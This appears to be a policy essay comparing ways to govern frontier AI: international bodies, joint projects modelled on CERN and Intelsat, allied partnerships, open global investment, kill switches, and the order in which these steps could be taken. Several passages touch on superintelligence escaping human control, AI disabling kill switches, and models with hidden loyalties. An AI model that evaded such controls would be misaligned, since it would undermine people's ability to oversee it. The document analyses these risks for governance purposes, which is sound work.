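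In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed an international body for cooperation on developing and regulating AI. He warned that the technology must not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025). A Chinese deputy foreign minister presented the plan to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany, and offered Shanghai as the headquarters. Li also promised to share open-source technology with developing countries.

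This addresses the concerns of countries that fear exclusion, and the United States has offered them little like it. But membership would not show that China accepted any limit on itself unless the organisation could examine Chinese data centres on the same terms as anyone else's.

### Calls to pace development

Some of the pressure for a limit comes from AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, calls for companies to admit outside evaluators and coordinate on the speed of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. This proposal is the most useful of the three to a future treaty, because evaluators would learn how to check a company's records before any government had to rely on the results. Companies would find it harder to coordinate on speed by themselves, because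 competition law may forbid it and each company would need proof that the others had slowed down.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might not keep control of a superintelligence far more capable than themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's report on the Shenzhen understanding. Such a law would bind only developers in the United States, so those in China could continue. But if the US government had already stopped its own companies, it could offer China inspections to confirm that they had stopped.

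## Shared ownership by states or by investors

An international limit restricts what developers may build, but it leaves companies or single governments in charge of everything it allows. States could instead share control of the developer itself. They might own it jointly, as they own CERN, or buy its shares alongside private investors. Any such arrangement needs rules on who may join, who pays and how to count votes, as well as a way to stop the strongest member from ignoring the result.

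### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for most of them to build alone. It now has 25 members. Each pays according to its national income and has one vote in the governing council, so Germany provides about a fifth of the budget but has the same vote as Estonia. Its convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

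Belfield finds one useful lesson for AI in CERN, which grew one machine at a time. Its members could see how each accelerator performed before they paid for a bigger one. A joint AI project could similarly pay for one computing cluster at a time, with a new funding decision every year or two.

Belfield thinks the comparison fails in other respects. Particle physics has few military uses, so rival states can work on it together and share what they find, whereas a frontier model is worth stealing. CERN also spends only a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while he expects the largest AI clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States seems unlikely to pay for most of such a cluster and accept one vote among 25.

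### Intelsat and the shrinking American vote

Intelsat had a voting system that a dominant country could accept. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, tells its history. In the 1961 speech that set the goal of a moon landing, John F. Kennedy also committed the United States to a worldwide satellite network. The country had the technology to build the network alone, but Kennedy's government wanted developing countries to see it beat the Soviet Union. The telephone company AT&T had its own plans, but it would probably have served only rich countries. Congress therefore created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, to set up the network with other countries.

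In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements. Members invested money and paid for the service. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites.

Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network, and the United States had 60.1%. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the extra 12.5% dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not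 block them.

The American position weakened in 1973, when permanent agreements replaced the interim ones. The new agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the network, and a new assembly gave each country one vote. COMSAT lost its management role after a transition that ended in 1979. Regional networks also became more acceptable, and competition from them and from fibre-optic cables led members to privatise Intelsat in 2001.

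The United States had expected to lose influence. It wanted control of the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and in exchange it promised to renegotiate later. Both sides thought Europe would catch up technically, so the Europeans had reason to wait and the Americans had reason to settle quickly. With AGI, the leader's advantage might grow instead. Forethought recognises that the United States might then be less willing to make this trade. Even if it did, its allies would renegotiate from a weaker position than they started with.

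### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill based a plan on this precedent in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The nine founding members would include the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the chip industry depends on their companies. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. China and other countries could become ordinary members by buying shares and accepting the rules.

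| Shareholders | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies, which get no votes | 23% |

Members agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its permission. The project hires one or more existing companies to do the work and pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he hopes it would also put the project far enough ahead to stop and start when it needed to. Supporters of a national project hope for the same kind of lead.

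Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include which company to hire, what values and limits to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to publish its weights. Forethought's overview of this research, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), explains that letting the United States run the project from day to day, while giving other countries a real say over a few decisions, would make the United States more likely to join and would limit bureaucracy.

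A country that stays outside is still in good standing if it trains no model above the threshold without permission and does not attack members. It receives some of the profits, paid access to certain models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that breaks these conditions loses all AI-related trade. The benefits are meant to make theft, sabotage and racing less attractive. But a dependent country would have little choice, as with Belfield's chip agreement.

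The United States has reasons to accept this plan. Its allies could share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee the supply of chipmaking equipment, some of which only the Dutch company ASML makes. They could also threaten to withhold these things or to build a rival project. European countries created Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly in jet airliners, and it now has more than half the market. Forethought thinks American leaders would give up much more if they expected an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't expect one.

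MacAskill describes the plan as unfinished and has grown more doubtful about it. He explains why in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the same text. He now thinks AI's improvement of its own software is more likely to have muted effects, and ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI do what people want. Both would weaken the case for putting all frontier work in one place.

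### One vote under the plan

Suppose the United States wants to publish a model's weights. This is a major decision, so six of the nine founders must agree, and the votes in favour must reach 66.7%. The plan does not specify how the 15% is divided among the other eight founders, so this example gives each an equal 1.875%.

If all nine founders vote yes, they have 67% of the votes, and the proposal barely passes. If Germany alone votes no, the total is 65.1%, and the United States needs another 1.5 points from countries that have bought shares. If three founders vote no, the proposal still has the six founders it needs but only 61.4% of the votes, so the United States needs another 5.3 points from those countries. Until other countries buy shares, each of the eight smaller founders can block a major decision. Nothing can pass if the United States votes no, because all the other countries together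 have 48%.

The draft treaty leaves out the requirement that six founders agree. The United States could therefore publish the weights against the wishes of all eight allies if newer members with 15% of the votes supported it. A small country that needed American aid or protection might well give its support.

The result also depends on which shares are counted. MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the votes, which means counting every share, including companies' nonvoting shares. If only voting shares counted and only the founders had bought any, the United States would have 52 of 67 points, or 78%. Under the draft treaty, it could then make every major decision alone. A final treaty would need to specify which shares count toward the total and restore the founders' requirement. Otherwise, the allies could pay for shares that gave them no real say in major decisions.

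### The allied partnership

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which Lockheed Martin leads under American direction. Allies joined at different levels, and those that paid more could get more technology and contracts. The programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

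The partnership would begin with a pilot. Members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model on it. If the pilot went well, they would pay for a bigger cluster. Chipmakers would gradually move to selling their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. This would draw private developers in without banning their work. Licensed companies or agencies in each member country could then adapt the finished models, much as nuclear power stations use fuel from a central enrichment plant.

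Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a national one, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are his own judgements, and several depend on the allies having real influence, even though he expects them to have no formal vote. He considers deciding by consensus, by one vote per country, or by a mixture of membership and money, as at the World Bank, but thinks any of these could lead to deadlock or to the United States being outvoted. The United States would probably consult its partners and then decide, and partners who disagreed could only complain or leave.

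Leaving is a weak threat for a country that has already paid, and the leading country can also expel a partner. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, in which Turkey had invested more than a billion dollars, for buying a Russian air-defence system. The partnership might still be safer than a national project, because planning a surprise attack would be hard with a dozen governments watching. But ranking it first for legitimacy seems too generous unless the allies can sometimes outvote or block the United States.

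### Restricting only the most dangerous abilities

Most plans for a joint project move all frontier development inside it. Forethought summarises an alternative in which the project restricts only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research. Developers could continue to build systems that are good at other things, such as forecasting or reasoning about ethics. This would give people better tools for dealing with AI's risks, give countries less reason to race, and take less business from companies. MacAskill's draft treaty includes part of this idea. Any developer permitted to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP must accept checks that its model cannot meaningfully automate AI research.

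Forethought is rightly uncertain whether this is technically possible. AI research is largely programming, mathematics and experiment design, which are also among the most useful things a commercial model can do. A developer could leave machine learning papers out of the training data, but a model with strong general programming skills might learn much of the subject from a few documents. The restriction would also leave the joint project with the only AI systems able to improve AI, so its members would have even more reason to care who controlled the project.

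### Open global investment

Bostrom would leave development to companies and let the world invest in them. He argues that this could start at once, since several large AI companies already sell shares to the public, while a treaty would take years. The investment plan also wouldn't need a huge contribution from governments.

In one version, a single company in the United States sells three classes of shares. Every share earns the same profit, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy class A. The other classes could be limited to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI, with class C going to the founders and other key parties. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country.

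The different classes allow profits to be shared widely without sharing control. Suppose the company has 900 class A shares, 90 of class B and 10 of class C. The owners of the ten class C shares have 10,000 of the 11,800 votes, or 85%. If Chinese investors bought 200 class A shares, they would receive 20% of the profits and have 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrations. He would like both profits and votes to be widely distributed, but people who control a company rarely want to give up that control.

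Foreign investors would also have to believe that the United States would not seize the company once it became very valuable. Bostrom suggests public promises, laws and treaties against nationalisation and confiscatory taxes. The company could put some intellectual property in overseas holding companies and some data centres abroad, so that a seizure would not take everything it owned. Wealthy and powerful shareholders in many countries, including the United States, would have a personal reason to oppose one.

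The host government would still regulate the company and could stop it from deploying a dangerous model, so a project would need the agreement of both. However, strong protection for investors can make regulation expensive. After the Fukushima disaster, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations early, and the Swedish company Vattenfall brought a claim under an investment treaty. Germany settled in 2021 and paid Vattenfall about €1.4 billion. An AI treaty would need to let governments halt dangerous work without compensating shareholders for lost profits.

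Another objection is that this model rewards the people who imposed risks on everyone else. If outsiders buy existing shares, the money goes to founders and early investors. Higher taxes on very large gains could return some of it to the public, although taxes close to 100% would amount to the confiscation that investors fear.

### Measuring who has a stake

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare his model with a national project. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. It is based on a curve that shows what share of the total the 10% of people with the smallest stakes own, then the 20% with the smallest stakes, and so on. The coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under this curve.

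If a fraction p of humanity holds equal stakes and everyone else has nothing, the curve stays at zero until it reaches the owners, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area underneath is a triangle with base p and height 1, so B = p/2 and the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are 4.2% of humanity, which gives a national project a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom puts the coefficient for world stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so his model is slightly more equal by this measure.

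The same formula works for any coalition. The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI have about 760 million people out of 8.1 billion.

| Who holds equal stakes | Share of humanity | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 4.2% | 0.96 |
| The nine founders | 9.4% | 0.91 |
| China | 17% | 0.83 |
| The nine founders, China and India | 45% | 0.55 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0 |

The nine founders get the same score as the world's shareholders. But the plan gives Americans 52 of the founders' 67 points, while the 420 million people in the other eight countries share 15. If only the founders' shares are counted, the coefficient rises to 0.94. Giving outside countries a share of the profits would lower it again, and so would taxes on an AI company's profits if governments spent the revenue on services for everyone.

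Bostrom's figure for stock ownership is a rough estimate. He took a Gini coefficient of 0.889 from a survey of world wealth and adjusted it upwards because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The shareholders of one AI company might be a much narrower group than the owners of all the world's shares. His conclusion that open investment is fairer therefore depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

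### What the coefficient leaves out

By this measure, a Chinese national project would be fairer than open global investment, but only because China has so many people. The formula assumes that all citizens have an equal stake in what their government owns, yet Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Investors can also have a stake without much influence. In the United States, the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the 500 largest listed companies, although the money belongs to millions of savers.

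The coefficient also doesn't distinguish between profits and power. A poor farmer who received a small dividend from an AI company would be better off but have no more say in what the company trained. When votes depend on wealth, the poorest people have the least power to object, although they may have as much to lose as anyone. Bostrom acknowledges this but replies that the poorest people would have even less influence over an American national project. Pension funds, charities and governments could buy shares for people who cannot afford them.

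The coefficient also doesn't reflect that citizens can vote out a government but not a shareholder. But a Brazilian who objects to what the United States does can't vote in American elections.

Few polls ask whom people would trust to build or own powerful AI. The Pew Research Center asked about regulation instead in a 2025 survey of 25 countries. In the typical country, 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. This suggests that many people outside the United States would be uneasy about a project in which it made the final decisions, but Pew did not ask whether they would prefer a joint project.

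People outside the country that hosts the leading developer have different powers under each arrangement, and none gives them all an equal vote.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Company-led baseline | Buy products and some shares, and ask their own government to regulate local sales | A say in training, or protection if the host cuts off access |
| National project | Put pressure on the host through their own government | Shares, votes and any right to use the systems |
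| Open release | Run and alter a published model | A say in what developers train and publish |
| International agreement | Act through a government that votes on the rules | Much power against the two leading states |
| Allied partnership | Act through an allied government that the United States consults | A binding vote |
| Intelsat for AGI | Act through a member government, or receive some profits if theirs stays outside in good standing | For most of humanity, a vote on major decisions, unless their government buys in |
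| Open global investment | Buy shares, directly or through a fund | Votes in proportion to people instead of money |

### The first AGI project as a world government

Representation would matter far more if the first AGI project ended up governing everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen. Someone has to decide what the AI should do when its written principles are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's board. If AGI then improved itself very quickly, the board might soon control a superintelligence that could run most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival. The board might decide to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

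The project could rule the world only if progress were fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one place. If other developers caught up within months, or if new factories and experiments still took years, the project would be powerful but would not rule the world. A private company would be less likely to end up in this position, because its government could take it over first. Forethought takes the possibility of world government seriously enough to let it influence the design. That seems right, since nobody could redesign the project afterwards without the board's consent.

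If a democracy might turn authoritarian, a project controlled by several democracies is better than one controlled by a single government, because the others can resist. Forethought would fix each country's voting power in advance, because a country might otherwise use AI to create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote everyone else. It would also weight the votes, because with one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The arrangement should be temporary, since people will know more about how to govern a world with AGI once it exists and can advise them. MacAskill's treaty would expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

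More controversially, Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that every country governs. It argues that a worldwide project would require the United States to give up too much power, so insisting on one could lead to an American project instead. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good form of government, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a joint project. But the survey did not cover AI, and someone who would accept a strong leader at home may not want a foreign coalition in charge.

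Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and that including the whole world adds little more. This may be a reasonable way to count the variety of moral views in a project, but it is a poor test of legitimacy, because the nine founders would still exclude about 90% of the people their decisions could govern. The promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty would not make up for this, since by then no outsider could enforce it.

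### Spies, delays and rivals

A project with multinational staff is easier for spies to infiltrate. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, worked on the Manhattan Project and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield points out that several Americans did the same, so a national project would not be free of spies either. He would place the clusters in the United States under American security. Staff might need intrusive background checks and have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, which would drive some researchers away. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep secrets at all. Nine countries that already share intelligence or supply chains would find it easier, but they would represent less of the world.

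Joint projects can also be very slow. Seven partners, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, agreed in 2006 to build the ITER fusion reactor in France. They had hoped to begin operating it in about ten years, and now expect to start research in 2034. Intelsat was much faster. Its members signed the interim agreements two years after COMSAT was created, and its satellites covered the world five years later. It began with a small group, postponed the hardest disputes and left daily management to one company. An AI project could do the same, but even Intelsat's pace would be too slow if AGI were only two or three years away.

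Rivals may still stay outside a joint project. The Soviet Union launched its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small, and Intelsat kept almost all international satellite traffic for more than a decade. Forethought explains that most long-distance Soviet calls were domestic, so Moscow had little need for a worldwide system. China has much stronger reasons to want its own AI. Bostrom concedes that shares in an American company would not persuade China to give up its own efforts, though they might make it less desperate to win. A joint project therefore stops the race between its members, but stopping the race with outsiders would also require an agreement that those outsiders could verify.

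### When the host seizes the project

Shareholders have lost control of an internationally owned asset before. In 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, in which the British government owned 44% of the shares. Britain, France and Israel invaded, but American pressure forced them to withdraw. Egypt kept the canal and later compensated the shareholders. Allies can also lose access to a project they helped build. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, and Franklin Roosevelt promised Winston Churchill that British and American cooperation would continue after the war, but Congress ended it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

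Compensation would do little to help the other members if the host had seized a superintelligence, so several proposals would let them switch the project off. In Bostrom's version, each of M countries has a secret key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which run only while at least N messages arrive. Stopping them therefore requires M − N + 1 countries to withhold their messages. With nine countries and N set at 4, the computers would keep running if five countries withheld their messages, but would stop if a sixth did. No single government could blackmail the others, and a thief would need to steal several keys to keep the computers running.

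Belfield describes a similar control built into the chips, which would not start a large training run until every party had approved it. MacAskill would give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches. He suspects the United States would refuse, and in Forethought's footnotes he suggests a milder version in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

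MacAskill would also split the key to the encrypted weights among the founders, so that any six of them together could unlock the weights. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a random curve whose equation has six unknown numbers. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points are enough to work out the equation and recover the key, but five give no information about the key.

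This protects the weights only in storage. To run the model, the project has to unlock them, and whoever controls the building could then try to copy them from the machines. A host that planned a seizure could also secretly stockpile chips that have no switch. MacAskill's plan would put half of the project's computing power on American soil, and Belfield's would put all of it there. Moving more of it abroad would make a seizure harder but give foreign spies more buildings to attack. The switches would have to work before the host's AI was good enough to disable them, and the other members would have to be willing to use them against their most powerful ally.

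## How the paths depend on and obstruct one another

Timing matters for the kill switches in a joint project, and for other measures too. Some measures need others in place first, and some can't be undone. For example, nobody can recall model weights after they are published, although a government can repeal a reporting duty. Anyone choosing between a national project, open release and international control therefore also has to decide what to do first.

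### State control before a treaty

A government can credibly promise to limit AI training only if it can make its companies comply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a national regulator has legal authority over companies at home but limited reach beyond its borders. A treaty on training therefore has to work through each party's domestic law. To enforce a cap, the United States would need a new law requiring companies to report large training runs and stop any above the cap. China's rules for generative AI do not cover unreleased research, so they would not be enough either, although Beijing could probably make companies comply without new rules.

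Licences, reports and inspections would give a government enough control to keep such a promise without merging the companies. A merger could also make the treaty harder to verify. Belfield argues that a national project could hide the start of a training run more easily than a joint one. Members of a joint project have to tell one another when a run will start, how long it will last and how much compute it will use, and they could pass some of this on to a rival.

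### A lead can buy a bargain or start a race

A country that is ahead can offer its rivals chips, access to its models or a promise to slow down. Belfield thinks a rival that cannot win the race has three options: accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten coercion, which could range from sanctions to military strikes. The leading country can use its lead to get an agreement only if the rival prefers one to coercion.

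The best time for the leader to offer terms is while its rival can still do harm, because both sides then gain from a deal. If the leader waits until its AI is far ahead, it has little reason to offer anything, and the rival has little reason to believe its promises. If the leader announces a race before offering terms, the rival may start racing too.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask how a national project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous and change course. They would prefer that no such project start. They rate it as having a high risk of losing control of AI, war and permanent bad government, but a low risk of misuse. These ratings are their own judgements, and they work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a worldwide halt.

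Good security can also weaken deterrence. Barnett and Scher point out that states can deter one another with the threat of sabotage only if security is strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see inside. A national project that guarded its weights and secrets perfectly would weaken this deterrent and make its rivals more anxious.

### Published weights and training caps

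A cap on training applies to future models and does not affect existing copies. A government that is unsure about a model can keep it closed this year and allow its release next year, but it cannot recall a model once it is released. This is a good reason to delay releasing a model close to a danger threshold, but a poor reason to delay one far below it.

A cap on training also limits future open models. Open models trail closed ones by several months, so they would keep improving at first and then catch up with the best models the cap allows. Without a rule on publication, everyone could therefore end up with the most capable AI the treaty permits. That would be fine if the cap left a wide safety margin, but users could cross a narrow one with better algorithms and further training on their own machines.

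Open models can also make an agreement less attractive to join. The Intelsat for AGI proposal would let countries pay for access to certain models, but that access is worth less if they can download something nearly as good for free.

### Outsiders

A joint project binds only its members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats a single superintelligence built by an outsider as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange. If that is right, a joint project would need a separate, enforceable ban that covered outsiders.

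| Step | Enables | Delays or hinders | Rules out | Can a government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties and licences | An international agreement, because the state can keep its word | Quick or secret training | Nothing | Yes, by changing the law |
| National project | A bargain with rivals, or a joint project if it later admits partners | An agreement, if rivals respond by racing | Domestic competitors, if the state merges or bars them | Only while its leaders still obey |
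| Publishing a model's weights | Use and study by anyone with enough chips | Any later limit on that model's abilities | A recall | No |
| Cap on training compute | More time for safety research and inspections | A national or joint project that wants larger models | Legal open models trained above the cap | Yes, by raising the cap |
| Joint project | Shared control, and records that could reassure a rival | Separate projects by its members | Nothing that outsiders do, without a separate ban | Partly, because members who leave keep what they have learned |

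### Belfield's four institutions as a package

Belfield's package starts with domestic rules, adds an international agency and a chip agreement, and ends with an allied project to build frontier AI. Chips provide the incentive to comply throughout. A company that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier training run, and joining the chip agreement might be a condition for joining the allied project.

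Governments, above all the American one, take each step when the previous one seems to have worked, so no single event triggers the whole package. Belfield says they need not commit to the agency or the chip agreement soon, because the United States will probably strengthen its export controls anyway, which keeps both options open. But the United States has since loosened those controls several times. Trump also revoked the federal reporting requirement, part of the package's first step, four months after Belfield's paper appeared.

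The package could also be too slow. Belfield expects it to take years or decades, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency did not agree on its model rules for inspections until thirteen years after its founding. If AGI is a few years away, it would probably arrive before inspections began.

Belfield argues that cheating would be hard to sustain because chips go out of date within years or even months, so a developer cut off from new chips would soon fall behind. This is true of a developer that wants to stay at the frontier, but much less so of one that wants a particular dangerous ability, because better algorithms make its old chips more useful every year.

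China comes last in this sequence. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, and he leaves agreements with adversaries until the allied project is well established, when China would have the most to fear from it. Scher and colleagues sketch the opposite order, in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and other states join later. The declaration would include a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They call this a hypothetical path and do not recommend it.

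The diplomacy of 2026 looks more like this second path. Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel and on human involvement in military decisions while the United States still had no federal reporting duty. Declarations like these are quick to make because they need no new laws, but that also makes them hard to check. A government can talk to its rival and write rules for its own companies at the same time.

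### MacAskill's one-month convention

William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which Forethought published in January 2026 as unfinished work, proposes that the United States commit now to pausing frontier development for one month once AI crosses a threshold. During that month, governments would meet to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

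The threshold marks the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it, using technical tests, investment and economic statistics as guidelines. The panel should act early enough that AI is not yet seriously dangerous and other countries can still put pressure on the United States, but late enough that politicians can see what is coming and negotiators can use good AI advisers. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights, though MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say.

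MacAskill chose a month because a leading country could stop work for that long and still keep most of its lead. If its rivals kept working, a country six months ahead would lose a sixth of its lead, but one only two months ahead would lose half, and MacAskill accepts that the plan might then fail. Think tanks and others would also have a reason to work on the issues ahead of time if they knew the talks were planned, and the month could be extended if negotiators needed longer.

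The panel might trigger the pause at the wrong time. Winter and Bullock (2026) report in *Radical Optionality* that engineers at some frontier companies say current AI already writes most of the code for the next generation. One expert might see that as the start of an intelligence explosion and another as ordinary progress. A president who did not want to pause could also appoint experts who would never find that AI had crossed the threshold. MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work past the threshold unless the government kept its promise.

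If AI improved drastically within days or weeks, the month-long pause would begin too late. MacAskill considers this very unlikely and would reduce the danger by having the pause start automatically. He also admits that the extra month would give spies more time, but he thinks most governments would gain more from taking part in the talks than from theft.

A harder problem is that the United States might soon be too powerful for anyone to hold it to the treaties. MacAskill's best answer is that the treaties could move further development into an international collaboration, but the members would have to design the collaboration before the month began. Even the conference that completed the United Nations Charter in 1945 took two months, and the great powers had drafted much of the text the year before. MacAskill considers early regulation of each issue the strongest alternative to his plan.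 It would also help the plan, because negotiators with finished drafts would have a much better chance of agreeing within a month.

### Building capacity before deciding

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for transformative AI without committing to any of the three paths. They argue that nobody can yet predict what it will do, and that a government needs years to hire experts and set up secure ways of handling information. They therefore recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate later.

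Their measures include reports to government, public safety policies, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, better security and more government testing. The burden can be small. They say the reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Their proposal would also let an agency decide which models count as frontier models, instead of fixing the definition in statute. A Californian bill of 2024 would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its leading system.

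This strategy can work with more than one trigger. Legislators could write "if-then" rules that the responsible agency would apply when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test. The advantage is that legislators agree on the response before they know which company it will affect. But Congress would have to pass the rules first, and it passed only 27 laws in 2023.

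Winter and Bullock discuss the objection that a government given new powers will use them where they aren't needed. They reply that their measures mostly give the government information and skill, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They leave out wider emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, but concede that a government might need similar powers in a real emergency. They also suggest a law requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Their reply is convincing for reporting and testing, but without wider emergency powers, a president facing a sudden danger would have to improvise with old laws, as the Pentagon did.

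The strategy could also fail if a government waits too long for evidence. A developer may publish dangerous weights, or a rival may start a race, before anyone has proof that action is necessary, and some choices then disappear. Keeping options open therefore sometimes requires an early restriction, such as a rule that developers must test their most capable models before publishing them.

Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let countries halt dangerous AI development together. They argue that even people who oppose a halt should want humanity to be able to order one. Much of the work is the same as in Winter and Bullock's plan, but an Off Switch also needs cross-border monitoring and control over chips, so it would take longer to build and be easier to abuse.

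### A break-even example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can show when a national project would be worth its dangers. Suppose racing and theft could lead to one kind of disaster and abuse of power to another, both equally bad, and at most one of these disasters happens. The probability of disaster is then the sum of their probabilities.

| Arrangement | Racing and theft | Abuse of power | Total |
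|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| National project, small safety gain | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| National project, large safety gain | 5% | 6% | 11% |

The project raises the risk of abuse by four percentage points, so it makes the country safer overall only if it cuts the risk from racing and theft by more than four points, to below 6%.

The order of steps can change the result. If Congress set up independent oversight before the merger, and that oversight held the risk of abuse to 4%, even the small safety gain would bring the total risk down to 11%. Regulation without a merger might lower it further. If a common limit on the companies cut the risk from racing and theft to 8% and left the risk of abuse at 2%, the total would be 10%.

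The result also depends on how bad each disaster is. Suppose abuse of power is k times as bad as a disaster from racing or theft. With the large safety gain, the companies score 10 + 2k and the project 5 + 6k, so the project is better only if k is below 1.25. With the small gain, k must be below 0.75. Someone who thinks people could eventually recover from a dictatorship but not from extinction might well choose a low k and favour the project.

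Forethought's comparison of one project with several leans the other way, partly because it puts the probability of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many other estimates. It does not model this trade-off and says a higher probability could reverse its conclusion.

### Facts that would change the choice

The size of the American lead over China affects almost every plan. Forethought would view a merger of American companies more favorably if China had too little compute to respond, because the American lead would then grow. The chip figures for 2026 offer some evidence that China does have too little, but a country that far ahead in compute also has less need to merge its companies.

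The case for each path also depends on whether attack outpaces defence. The crypto pioneer Vitalik Buterin has proposed investing heavily in technologies that favour defenders. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be enough, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, each copy of a very capable model adds danger, which favours tight control by a state or a treaty. If defenders can keep up, open release and competing companies become much safer. The balance between attack and defence may well differ between software and biology.

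Strong domestic institutions lower the risk of abuse in a national project and also help the alternatives. Forethought points out that running a national project well and regulating several companies well both require a competent government, so a country that could not run the project well would probably regulate badly too.

The quality of verification determines how much a country risks by making an agreement. If inspectors could find a hidden training run before it finished, a government could accept a limit without fear of falling behind. Otherwise, it would want to keep a lead as insurance, and its rivals would want one too.

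### Measures that help on every path

Governments can act before settling these questions. Better protection for model weights would help companies, a national project and a joint one, and would help prevent thieves from releasing a closed model. Methods for finding hidden loyalties would help anyone who relies on a model someone else trained. Forethought recommends work on both, whether there is one project or several.

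A register of advanced chips would help enforce today's export controls and could later support a treaty. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. With reporting duties and whistleblower protections, people could warn a regulator about a company, a legislature about a national project, or inspectors about a breach of an agreement, provided the law allowed them to report to each of these bodies.

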